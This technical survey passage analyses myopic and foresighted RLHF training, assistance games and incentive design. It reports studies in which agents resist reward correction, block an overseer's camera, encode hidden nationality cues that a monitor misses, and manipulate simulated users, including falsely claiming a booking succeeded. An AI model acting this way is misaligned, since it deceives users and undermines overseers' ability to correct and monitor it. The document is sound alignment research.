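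A correctly specified learner behaves very differently from the straight line in the running example. Suppose the learner knows the shape of the utility hill but not whether its top is at y = 0 or y = 2, which are equally likely. It would score 10 after the penalty in the first case and 9.61 in the second, so the first reward is easier to score well on. The learner can choose whether to find out where the top is, but no output can be expected to make the first case more probable. An output at y = 1 gets a grade of 7.41 in both cases, so the learner learns nothing from it. An output at y = 0 gets either 10 or 3.01, each with a 50% chance, and the grade reveals where the top is.

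Solving these games has been hard at realistic scale. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work used around ten possible reward parameters or fewer, while its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for repeated play in which the human and the assistant learn separately. The algorithms guarantee that the pair's long-run average reward is at least about 63% of what the best joint policy would earn. This guarantee requires the human to follow one of the algorithms too, which would be difficult for an ordinary evaluator.

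### When a cooperative assistant hides information

The original analysis of assistance games assumed that both players see the whole state of the world. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They ask whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goal would ever choose an action that leaves the human less informed than another action with the same effect on the world and on immediate reward.

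The best assistant must sometimes hide or distort what the user sees. In one example, a user picks a software version from a list, and only the assistant can see which versions are compatible with the rest of the system. If hiding entries is its only way to communicate, the best assistant hides the incompatible ones. In another example, the assistant makes two similar computers look like different types, because the user's choice then reveals a preference that will matter later.

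The third reason is human error. A user must choose between two command options, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7. A short help page shows only which option is better, while the full manual also gives its value. Emmons and colleagues model a person who makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. With their settings, the user gets an average value of 3.93 with the short page and 3.86 with the manual, because a reader who learns that only 1 is at stake chooses less reliably.

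The first two reasons disappear if the players can communicate freely and understand each other. If the human responds optimally and the assistant has no private information, some optimal solution also avoids interference. The third reason can remain even when neither player has private information.

Emmons and colleagues also describe a case where an assistant that shares the user's goal does best by being open. The assistant installs software that fails half the time, and the user then decides whether to run an experiment worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. With error logging off, the user's best choice is not to run it, which gives a value of 0. Turning logging on raises the expected value to 0.5, so the optimal assistant turns it on. Earlier work had shown that RLHF can reward hiding such errors, because seeing them lowers the evaluator's opinion of the result.

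A shared reward removes the motive to make a bad outcome look good, but these results show that it doesn't ensure the evaluator sees everything relevant. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs. Evaluators who label outputs for a reward model rarely know the policy.

### Judging the future by the current reward

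Everitt and colleagues analyse incentives with *causal influence diagrams*, graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects, with special nodes for the agent's decisions and rewards. The agent can gain reward by influencing a variable only if a path of arrows leads from a decision through that variable to a reward. Their remedies remove such paths.

The test case is a gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Passing the user corrects the function, and stepping on two special tiles changes which objects it rewards. A standard agent uses the tiles to make the function reward both objects, then collects both.

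In *current-reward optimisation*, the agent judges every predicted future by the reward function it has now. If φₖ denotes the reward parameters at step k, the agent at that step maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; φₖ) over future states Sₜ. A standard agent uses R(Sₜ; φₜ), which credits it for future changes in φ. The effect of the substitution depends on how the agent forecasts its own later actions:

| Agent | Behaviour in the gridworld |
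|---|---|
| Current reward, expecting later actions to follow any changed reward | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Current reward, planning as if the reward will not change | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, and gathers diamonds |

The first agent protects its mistaken reward function, because a correction would redirect its later actions away from rocks. The second has no reason to seek or resist the correction. This holds if the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and if rewards depend only on the state of the world. If people could inspect the function, for example, an agent might gain by changing it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

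The myopic update in RLHF has the same form as the second agent's objective, so in the running example it adds no flattery and drifts to y ≈ 3.96.

Everitt and colleagues describe two further remedies, which let the agent anticipate corrections without influencing them. In *direct learning*, the agent treats the user's data as evidence about a fixed intended reward, as in an assistance game. In the *counterfactual* version, also proposed by Armstrong and colleagues, the agent optimises the reward function that would have resulted if a fixed, safe policy had been acting instead. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but that message is not evidence of what the envelope would have contained.

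In the running example, if the counterfactual remedy uses a safe policy that produces y = 1, the weight is 7.41 whatever the trained policy does. The trained policy then moves to y ≈ 37, where true utility is almost zero. For a reward model, the remedy amounts to offline training on a fixed policy's outputs, which brings back the problem that retraining was meant to solve.

Neither remedy removes the incentive to gather information. Everitt and colleagues note that this incentive is usually desirable but could even lead the learner to forcefully interrogate the user.

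### How an outer loop restores the incentive

A myopic update rule may not keep the whole training procedure myopic. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study learners that change the distribution of their own inputs. A news recommender, for example, can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by making its users more predictable. They call an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and they built small "unit tests" to find out which algorithms cause the learner to act on it.

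One test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. The designers want a myopic learner, so an agent passes this test if it defects. In a second test, a model predicts two random numbers, each with mean zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for the second number adds at least 0.25 to the model's expected squared error now but makes the first number perfectly predictable on the next step.

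Plain learning algorithms passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The reward and the myopic inner update stayed the same, but large populations often failed the tests. This outer loop compares learners after their earlier actions have taken effect, so it copies those whose actions made later conditions easier.

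A longer horizon only partly explains why population-based training failed, since it failed even when it made a selection after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it also exploits a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now has probably just cooperated and is collecting the benefit. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, can make the same mistake without any outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time even though its objective counted only the immediate reward.

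Their countermeasure, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's investment goes to the next. In most settings this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training raised accuracy but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and context swapping didn't fix this.

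The unit tests are simple by design, and they show that the effect can occur but don't measure how large it would be in a language model. They still support the earlier concern that developers who keep the policies that score best after retraining may favour ones that influenced the reward model.

### Cutting chosen causal paths

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises these remedies. Designers first mark part of the world as *delicate*, meaning hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The paper's example is a person's political beliefs. The agent then maximises only the effect of its actions that does not pass through the delicate part. To calculate this effect, the designers replace the delicate variables with the values they would have taken under a default action.

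If the delicate variable in the running example is the weight w, and the default output is d, the objective becomes

(U(d)/d) · y − 0.1y²

The fraction is the weight that the default output d would have produced, so the policy's choice of y cannot change it. The myopic update and the counterfactual remedy both remove the policy's influence in this way and differ only in d, which is the policy's current output in the myopic update and a fixed safe output in the counterfactual remedy.

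Experiments cannot in general identify these effects beyond a single time step, because no experiment lets an action influence one part of the world while the delicate part responds as if the action had been different. Designers therefore also need a causal model good enough to simulate how the delicate part would have responded. This is feasible for a reward model, which developers can refit on a default policy's outputs, but much harder for an evaluator's beliefs.

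### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A policy that ignores all later consequences may be useless for long tasks. *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) therefore relies on an overseer's foresight. It trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. The paper proves that the agent then has an incentive to control the current step's reward and approval, but not later states or rewards.

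The experiments compare MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on identical rewards, so the difference comes from how far back later rewards count:

| Task | What ordinary training learned | What MONA learned |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code that passes them | Valid but trivial tests, and poor code | Better code on separate, high-quality tests, despite a lower training reward |
| Summarise a loan application without nationality, then decide from the summary | Hints of nationality that the monitor missed | About the best score possible without using nationality |
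| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera and score twice | Push in one box |

The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third was a gridworld. In the loan task, nationality determined the correct answer, while cash flow matched the correct answer only 70% of the time. Changing the stated nationality greatly reduced the ordinary agent's performance but didn't affect MONA's, which is good evidence that the ordinary agent's decisions depended on nationality. The evidence that training against the monitor caused the concealment is weaker, because in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality and the agent still encoded it indirectly.

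The test-writing task most closely resembles retraining a reward model, because the agent's first action determines how its second is judged. The task is also artificial, since the model was prompted to be a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

MONA works only if approval does not depend on what happens after the agent acts. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from the agent's summary. The agent learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, and the unwanted behaviour returned. The requirement is a problem for iterative RLHF, where judgements of past outputs shape later scores. The theorem covers only the steps within one episode, so it does not rule out influence across rounds of retraining.

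MONA also does not prevent misbehaviour that increases reward within a single step, and the paper gives sycophancy as an example. Myopic training eliminated the flattery in the running example only because the reward model could not detect it. If the reward model had learned that flattery predicts high grades, a myopic policy would flatter too.

MONA agents may also be less capable, because they won't learn good strategies that their overseers fail to recognise. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues present the method as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and do not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

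### Influence without an incentive

The main objection to all of these designs is that a policy can change its reward model even when its objective doesn't reward the change. The myopic policy in the running example gets no credit for moving w, yet it moves w and ends far past the best output. Krueger and colleagues' recommenders also shifted their users' interests without an outer loop.

Krueger and colleagues accept the distinction and argue that it is often an advantage. A learner rewarded for keeping people's preferences constant would have an incentive to stop them changing their minds, even in response to good arguments, whereas a learner with no incentive either way leaves such changes alone.

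Farquhar, Carey and Everitt add that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part of the world is *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure but survives random fumbling. A myopic learner would then have no incentive to search for a weakness, and stability would make it unlikely to do harm by accident.

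The reply is convincing when the reward model is accurate enough that ordinary changes in the policy do little harm. The straight line in the running example does not meet this condition. A single bad run can show that a system is unstable, but Farquhar, Carey and Everitt regard proving stability as an open problem.

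## Does foresight correct the reward model or manipulate the evaluator?

In the running example, a foresighted policy stops close to the best output because its update accounts for the effect on later scores. Gauthier and colleagues call such a policy "naturally self-correcting", since it avoids outputs whose scores will fall when the reward model retrains. Research on incentives emphasises that the policy also favours outputs whose scores will rise after retraining, and a score can rise because the evaluator was misled.

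These descriptions are compatible because one concerns errors in the reward model's predictions of what the evaluator would say, and the other concerns the evaluator's own errors about what is good.

### Which error foresight removes

Let V(x, y) be the grade that the evaluator records, which may differ from the true utility U(x, y). As before, a reward model that trains on grades by squared error and includes an unpenalised constant b has errors that average to zero over the policy's outputs. Those errors are relative to the recorded grades, so the policy's average reward is

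E[ r ] = E[ V ] = E[ U ] + E[ V − U ]

If the evaluator's grades are accurate, the last term is zero and a leading policy maximises average true utility minus the KL penalty, as before. If the grades are inaccurate, the policy maximises that same quantity plus the evaluator's average error. Foresight therefore removes any gain the policy could get from the reward model's errors, but leaves the full gain from the evaluator's errors.

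An evaluator who overrates every response by the same amount does no harm here, because the extra term is then the same for all policies. Errors that vary with the policy's behavior can do harm.

Old training data weakens the result even when every grade is accurate. Suppose the current policy's outputs make up a tenth of the training set. The reward model's errors now average to zero over the whole set, so if it underrates the old outputs by 0.1 on average, it must overrate the new ones by 0.9 on average. A leading policy can gain from that error.

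### Why comparisons give a weaker guarantee

This result does not carry over directly to Bradley-Terry training, because comparisons leave the constant b undetermined, but sometimes the differences between scores are enough. Suppose evaluators in the running example compare the policy's output with the starting manner, y = 0, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with U as the score. The line through the origin gives y = 0 a score of zero, so the best fit is wy = U(y) − U(0). The leader then maximises the same function as before, minus a constant, and again chooses y ≈ 1.94.

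The guarantee fails when the reward model can't distinguish good responses from bad ones. Suppose it gives every response from a new policy the same score and every reference response a score of zero. Nine out of ten new responses are better than the reference by 1 unit of utility, so each wins 73% of the time. The tenth is worse by 9 units and almost never wins. On average the new policy is no better than the reference, but it wins 66% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score of 0.65. A safer policy whose responses are all better than the reference by 0.6 units would score only 0.6.

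A leader would choose the risky policy, which occasionally ends in disaster, even though the labels are accurate and the reward model fits them as well as it can. A reward model trained on grades would have given that policy an average score of zero. In this respect, the case for foresight is weaker for comparisons, which developers mostly collect, than for the grades used in most of the theory.

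### Letting the policy influence the labels

A more general version of the flattery example shows when manipulation outweighs the benefit of foresight. Its numbers are new calculations, not results from the papers.

Suppose that alongside y, the policy chooses an effort m, which might go into making an answer look better researched than it is. Each unit of m raises the evaluator's grade by 0.4 and lowers true utility by h. The effort also reduces the policy's payoff by 0.1m². The reward model is still r = wy, so it does not take m as an input.

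As with flattery, the myopic policy sets m = 0. For the foresighted policy, refitting makes the reward equal to the recorded grade, and the objective becomes

U(y) + 0.4m − 0.1y² − 0.1m²

The best choice of y is still about 1.94. The best m is 2, where another unit adds as much to the grade as it costs (0.4 = 0.2m).

| Policy | Is m an input to the reward model? | y | m | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
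| Myopic | No | 3.96 | 0 | 3.14 |
| Foresighted | No | 1.94 | 2 | 9.99 − 2h |
| Myopic, with exploration | Yes | 3.96 | 2 | 3.14 − 2h |
| Foresighted, with exploration | Yes | 1.94 | 2 | 9.99 − 2h |

When m is not an input, foresight gains 6.85 from a better choice of y and loses 2h from manipulation, where h is the harm per unit of m. Foresight is worse overall when h exceeds about 3.4.

The break-even point depends on how easily the evaluator can be swayed. If each unit of effort raises the grade by k instead of 0.4, the foresighted policy chooses m = 5k and causes 5kh of harm. Foresight is then a net loss when kh exceeds about 1.37. The flattery considered earlier had k = 2 and h = 1, so its harm outweighed the benefit of foresight.

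The lower half of the table covers the case in which the reward model can detect the manipulation effort m. Suppose the reward model is r = wy + vm and the policy sometimes varies m while exploring. The data then show that grades rise with m, and refitting sets v = 0.4. A myopic policy treats this v as fixed and raises m to 2, as much as the foresighted policy does. It still overshoots in y, so it ends up 6.85 worse than the foresighted policy however harmful the manipulation is. Without exploration, v would stay at its initial value, and if that value were 0, the policy would never learn to manipulate.

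A language-model reward model takes the whole answer as input, so it can learn to reward flattery. Even a reward model that does not detect flattery may reward the warm tone that usually accompanies it.

Influence is harder to trace when one output affects the label given to another. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that a single video of an agent's behaviour significantly shifted the preferences people gave afterwards. The paper suggests showing evaluators the latest policy's behaviour between rounds of labelling, because labels become more useful when people understand what the agent can do. A policy trained with foresight could then gain by behaving in ways that make evaluators more lenient later. A myopic policy would get no credit for this, because a reward model that scores one response at a time has no information about what the evaluator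 saw earlier. The study shows that an agent's behaviour can influence later labels, but the shift it measured was not caused by a policy trained to exploit this effect.

### The sign of the correction

With the evaluator's grade written as V, the exact correction in foresighted policy optimization (FPO) is

(V − r) · A, where A = ḡ · H⁻¹ · ∂r/∂φ

As before, ḡ is the average derivative of the policy's scores with respect to the reward model's parameters. A is positive if a refit that raises this response's score also raises the policy's average score. When A is positive, overrated responses lose reward and underrated ones gain it. When A is negative, both effects reverse.

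The reversal can be large. Suppose the policy is at the poor equilibrium, where y ≈ −1.33 and w ≈ −0.27. The linear reward model scores the best output, y = 2, at −0.53, while the evaluator would give it 10. Training on that output would raise w, which would lower the score of the policy's current output. The exact correction is therefore about −15.8, a heavy penalty on the best output. A small gradient step from −1.33 still goes in the right direction, because the exact term is accurate for small changes. The sign is a problem for methods that generate several very different candidates and train on the one with the highest corrected score.

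The relaxed correction replaces A with ‖∂r/∂φ‖², which is never negative, so it always penalises a response whose score exceeds its grade. This makes it more cautious than true foresight, because it penalises even the overestimates that a leading policy would profit from. Here it gives y = 2 a bonus of about 42.

Gauthier and colleagues tested part of this substitution in a small neural-network simulation by comparing the steering gradient with and without the inverse Hessian at 81 points during training. The two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 would mean identical directions). This supports dropping the inverse Hessian in this simulation, but the comparison doesn't test the replacement of ḡ by each response's own derivative, which changes the sign at y = 2.

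When the reward model learns from comparisons, even the relaxed correction can reward the policy for a response that the reward model overrates. Suppose that w = 1, the policy produces y = 1 and the reference response is y′ = 2. The reward model gives y a 27% chance of winning, but the true chance is 7%. Training on this pair raises w, which widens the gap in favour of y′ but also raises the score of y. The relaxed correction is +0.20, so the policy gets a bonus for producing y. This cannot happen in the running example if the reference is always y′ = 0.

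### When the correction rewards manipulation

Gauthier and colleagues remark that a response gets a bonus if producing it pushes the reward model towards overestimating that response. At first sight this contradicts their claim that foresight is self-correcting. Training a little more on a response moves its score towards its grade, so with accurate grades the score can't move past the true utility in this way. The remark becomes important when V exceeds U. The difference in the exact correction then splits into two parts:

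V − r = (U − r) + (V − U)

The part U − r corrects the reward model. If A is positive, the part V − U rewards the policy for a response that the evaluator overrates.

The choice of labels also determines whether a correction encourages or suppresses the effort m. Suppose m is not an input to the reward model. At m = 0, the different updates push on it as follows:

| Update | Labels used in the correction | Push on m |
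|---|---|---|
| Myopic | None | 0 |
| Exact FPO, γ = 1 | Evaluator's grades | +0.4 |
| Relaxed FPO | Evaluator's grades | +0.4γy² |
| Relaxed FPO | True utility | −hγy² |
| Lookahead FPO | None | 0 |

Relaxed FPO would suppress harmful manipulation if it had access to true utility, which it has in the published simulations. If the developer had only the evaluator's grades, relaxed FPO would encourage it instead. Lookahead FPO uses the latest change in a response's score, and in this example that score doesn't depend on m. If it did, a recent rise in v would increase the reward for manipulation.

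The published experiments cannot show which effect would dominate. In the language-model test, a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B both supplies the preferences and defines the true preferences. The policy's outputs cannot change how this evaluator judges, and the evaluator makes no errors by definition.

### Evidence that training can exploit evaluators

The most direct experiments use simulated users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a safety-tuned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from other language models playing users. They built about 128,000 opening prompts in four kinds of conversation:

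| Conversation | What earned higher ratings | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket with a broken tool | No mention of the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded |
| Advice on trying something risky | The user taking the risk | To omit the negative consequences |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

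In each round, the researchers used the top sixteenth of conversations as positive examples and the bottom sixteenth as negative ones. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model showed almost none outside the risky-advice setting. Tests on Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters gave similar results.

This can happen even when few users are vulnerable. When only 2% of the therapy-style users rewarded harmful encouragement, the policy learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not differ from the original model's. An average over all users can therefore hide a large evaluator error that affects only a few of them.

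The countermeasures had mixed effects. Making safety data up to 75% of the training mix did little to reduce the harm in therapy-style chats but improved the model's benchmark scores. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the policy from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead.

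These experiments have no separate reward model. Each response gets credit for the rating it received, as if a reward model predicted the simulated user's ratings perfectly. The experiments correspond to the case in which m is an input, and they confirm that a policy can learn manipulation without anticipating retraining. The risky-advice task does include a little foresight within a conversation, because the user's action affects a later rating that counts towards the policy's reward. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but training was too unstable for this to be good evidence that longer foresight is safe.

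The study's main weakness is that its users are simulated, and some of its tasks are deliberately unrealistic. In a 2024 experiment by Wen and co-workers, RLHF taught language models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding answers. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) cites a result in which human-judged performance rose by 9.4 while an oracle measure fell by 1.8. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators should be harder to exploit than users, because the policy usually has no information about the person who will judge it.

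### How much depends on exploration

Whether a myopic policy learns to manipulate depends on whether it ever tries manipulation. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, studied this by training 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on three of the same kinds of conversation. Half of the simulated users were exploitable. For each model, they measured how much more harmfully it treated exploitable users than other users, and then correlated this gap with model size:

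| Conversation | Correlation between size and harmful gap |
|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | −0.84 |
| Risky advice | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer in the therapy-style chats and more exploitative elsewhere. Further tests indicated that the reversal came from features of the tasks, including whether the prompt casts the model as a therapist and whether the model must infer which users are exploitable. Most safety benchmarks did not predict the outcome, but in the risky-advice task, models with safer scores on a sycophancy test exploited users less. The correlations come from only 11 models in a few families, so they are better evidence that the task matters than that size has a general effect.

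The training method also affects whether a model learns rare manipulative strategies. Williams and colleagues selected the ten best of 160 responses to different prompts, so a rare strategy could enter the training data if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five responses to the same prompt. If 1% of a model's responses are manipulative and get the highest ratings, they would make up about 16% of the positive examples under the first method. Under the second, 95% of the groups of five would contain no manipulative response. Safety training can therefore protect a policy by keeping harmful responses too rare for training to reinforce. Foresight could weaken this protection if its correction made rare responses more attractive, but neither study tested that.

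### How accurate real evaluators are

The case for foresight is strongest when the reward model is inaccurate and the evaluator is reliable. With user feedback, the opposite can be true. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on "Love" reactions to a chatbot's messages. Over ten past policy updates, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of these reactions. The paper still warns that training on this reward alone would give too much weight to positive tone. Foresight would have little error to correct in such an accurate reward model, but the answers users love would still not always be good ones.

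*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such a gap exists for some harmful responses. The study examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might disempower users by distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the more disempowering response. The data are observational, and Sharma and colleagues allow that some users may want to defer to the assistant. Still, a manipulative policy would need this kind of positive feedback to gain.

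Asking people to confirm their labels may not reveal the problem. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which people failed to notice 91% of the secret swaps the researcher made to their stated preferences. Wu also corrupted half of the labels used to train a reward model. Choosing responses by the model's score then worked no better than choosing at random, yet the score kept rising as selection became stricter. If corruption means random swaps, corrupting half the labels removes all information about which response is better, so the failure is unsurprising. The rising score is more worrying, because developers often have no other measure to watch. The result shows that labels can be unreliable, but it does not show that policies can manipulate them, because random errors would give a policy nothing to steer towards.

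### An experiment that could settle the disagreement

Gauthier and colleagues retrain a reward model but freeze the evaluator, while Williams and colleagues use exploitable evaluators without a reward model. A decisive experiment would combine the two and train myopic and foresighted policies under three conditions:

| Condition | Prediction for the myopic policy | Prediction for the foresighted policy |
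|---|---|---|
| Evaluator cannot be influenced | Exploits the reward model's errors | Higher true utility |
| Evaluator can be influenced, and the reward model receives the cause | Learns to manipulate if it explores | Manipulates about as much |
| Evaluator can be influenced, and the reward model does not receive the cause | Does not learn to manipulate | Manipulates more |

To create the last condition, researchers could let a simulated user's rating depend on earlier conversations and hide those conversations from the reward model. The reward model should also be too simple to represent true utility, since otherwise foresight would have nothing to correct. The foresighted update must use only the evaluator's labels, because access to true utility would suppress the manipulation the experiment is meant to detect. An independent judge, never used in training, would measure true utility.

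Researchers could then vary how strongly the policy can influence the evaluator and find where foresight stops helping. In the running example, that point is k × h ≈ 1.37. This figure depends entirely on the chosen curves and costs, and neither k nor h is known for a language model.

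## Can gradient methods find these equilibria?

Comparing myopic and foresighted policies assumes that training can produce both. Developers already run myopic training, but foresighted training needs an estimate of the steering term at every update. Even if the estimate is perfect, training may converge to a point other than the equilibrium in the theory, because gradient steps use only local information.

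### Partial and total derivatives

In *simultaneous gradient play*, the policy ascends J along ∂J/∂θ and the reward model descends L along ∂L/∂φ, each treating the other's parameters as fixed. In *leader-follower play*, the reward model still descends L along ∂L/∂φ, but the policy follows the total derivative dF/dθ, which includes the steering term.

Since both procedures respond only to their immediate surroundings, they need local definitions of equilibrium. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, use two. With J to be maximised and L to be minimised, they are:

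- *Differential Nash equilibrium*: ∂J/∂θ = 0 and ∂L/∂φ = 0, with ∂²J/∂θ² negative definite and ∂²L/∂φ² positive definite.
- *Differential Stackelberg equilibrium*: dF/dθ = 0 and ∂L/∂φ = 0, with d²F/dθ² negative definite and ∂²L/∂φ² positive definite.

If a function's slope is zero at a point and its second derivative there is negative definite, the function curves downwards in every direction and the point is a strict local maximum. The Nash definition requires the policy to be at such a maximum with the reward model held fixed, while the Stackelberg definition requires this after the reward model has adjusted to the policy.

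The running example has points of both kinds:

| Output y | Ordinary gradient | Leader's gradient | Type of point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.96 | 0 | −4.50 | Differential Nash |
| −1.33 | 0 | 0.98 | Differential Nash |
| 1.94 | 4.77 | 0 | Differential Stackelberg |
| 0, with w = 0 | 0 | Undefined | Neither, because the loss is flat in w |

Simultaneous gradient play is stable at both Nash points. If both sides use the same step size, a small disturbance at y ≈ 3.96 dies out for any step below about 0.14. Leader-follower play has only one stationary point, y ≈ 1.94, which is stable for small steps whichever side moves faster.

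But stability is a local property, so the starting point still matters. At y ≈ −1.33, the leader's gradient points toward 1.94, but the policy must cross y = 0 to get there. The best-fitting weight goes from about −27 at y = −0.1 to about 34 at y = 0.1. At y = 0 the Hessian is zero, so the formula for the steering term divides by zero. Fiez and colleagues' guarantees require the follower's best reply to change smoothly, so they don't cover this crossing.

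### Why results for zero-sum games don't transfer

Much of the convergence theory concerns zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The leader minimises a function f(p, q) over p, and the follower maximises it over q. For these games, Fiez and colleagues prove that leader-follower play can settle only at differential Stackelberg equilibria. They also prove that every stable differential Nash equilibrium is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium.

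Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, define a *local minimax point* as one where neither player can improve by a small move, once the leader's moves are judged by the follower's best nearby reply. If the follower's second derivative is negative definite, a point where both slopes are zero qualifies when the following quantity is positive definite:

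∂²f/∂p² − ∂²f/∂p∂q · (∂²f/∂q²)⁻¹ · ∂²f/∂q∂p

The first term is the leader's own curvature, and the rest is the curvature that the follower's reply adds.

One of their examples is f = −p² + 5pq − q² at the point (0, 0). If q stays at 0, the leader can lower f by moving p in either direction, so (0, 0) is not a Nash equilibrium. But the follower's best reply to p is q = 2.5p, which turns f into 5.25p², so the leader does best at p = 0. With tiny steps of equal size, simultaneous gradient play circles this point forever. If the follower moves even slightly faster than the leader, play spirals inwards.

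Jin and colleagues prove more generally that as the follower's speed advantage grows without limit, the stable resting points of ordinary gradient play become exactly the local minimax points, except for degenerate points where the follower's curvature is zero in some direction. The leader doesn't need a total derivative because its steering term is ∂f/∂q times the change in the follower's reply, and ∂f/∂q is zero at the follower's best reply.

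In iterative RLHF, the corresponding factor, ∂J/∂φ, is generally not zero at the reward model's best fit, because the policy's reward and the reward model's prediction error are different functions. In the example it equals y, which is about 3.96 at the simultaneous equilibrium. This is why a fast reward model gives a zero-sum leader the right gradient but leaves a myopic policy at that equilibrium. So a result about training an image generator against an adversary can't show that retraining the reward model thoroughly is enough.

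The guarantees are weaker in *general-sum* games (those that are not zero-sum), even with the total derivative. Fiez and colleagues warn that leader-follower play can cycle or settle at a point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader's formula gives the true slope of F only when the follower is at its best reply, which it usually isn't during training. Convergence alone therefore doesn't prove that the end point is a Stackelberg equilibrium. One would also have to check the curvature conditions there.

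For zero-sum games, Jin and colleagues show that some smooth functions have no local minimax point. They also show that finding the global solution is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

### Solving for the steering term

The steering term contains the inverse Hessian of the reward model's loss, but no one needs to compute that inverse. It is enough to find one vector s that satisfies

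H · s = ∂J/∂φ

and then multiply −s by the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂φ∂θ. Software can calculate the product of H with any given vector without storing H, so an iterative solver can find s from repeated products. In the example, s is 3.96/15.7, or about 0.25, and the mixed derivative is 17.8, which gives the steering term of −4.5.

An iterative solver may need many products when the loss is steep in some directions and almost flat in others. The Nyström method of Prakash and colleagues approximates s directly. It builds a low-rank approximation of H from sampled columns, then adds a small constant to the diagonal to make the matrix invertible. For a reward model with a million parameters, 20 columns contain 20 million numbers. The approximation is good when a few directions account for most of the curvature. In the remaining directions, the added constant largely determines the answer.

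Fiez and colleagues' *two-timescale* method reduces the work of training the follower, which takes a single gradient step per round instead of retraining fully. The leader's step size shrinks faster than the follower's, so the follower appears to the leader to have finished adapting. In zero-sum games the method converges to a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, and in general-sum games to some stable resting point. The proofs assume that, for every choice the leader makes, the follower's training has a single resting point and reaches it from any start. The method still needs the steering term.

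### Penalties that recover it from first derivatives

Penalty methods avoid second derivatives altogether. Shen and colleagues developed theirs for a reward designer who leads, but the idea also works for a policy that leads. The policy and an auxiliary reward model jointly maximise

J(θ, φ) − λ · [ L(θ, φ) − min over φ′ of L(θ, φ′) ]

The bracket measures how much worse φ fits the labels than the best reward model would. The method requires two reward models, one fitted normally and one fitted with a slight added incentive to score the policy's outputs highly. The difference between them shows how the fit responds.

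When λ = 100 and y ≈ 3.96, the normal fit scores the output at 3.143 and the tilted fit scores it at 3.153, an overestimate of 1/λ. The change in loss caused by a small move in y, multiplied by λ, contributes −4.50 to the policy's gradient, and the ordinary gradient adds only about 0.003. Their sum is the leader's gradient, computed without a Hessian. In this example, the solution to the penalised problem has exactly the leader's output, y ≈ 1.94, for every positive λ.

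The method is sensitive to noise because it multiplies a tiny difference by a large number. An error of 0.001 in the tilted score would change the estimated gradient by about 0.45, a tenth of its value. The method also needs grades for varied outputs because it must measure how changes in the policy affect the loss.

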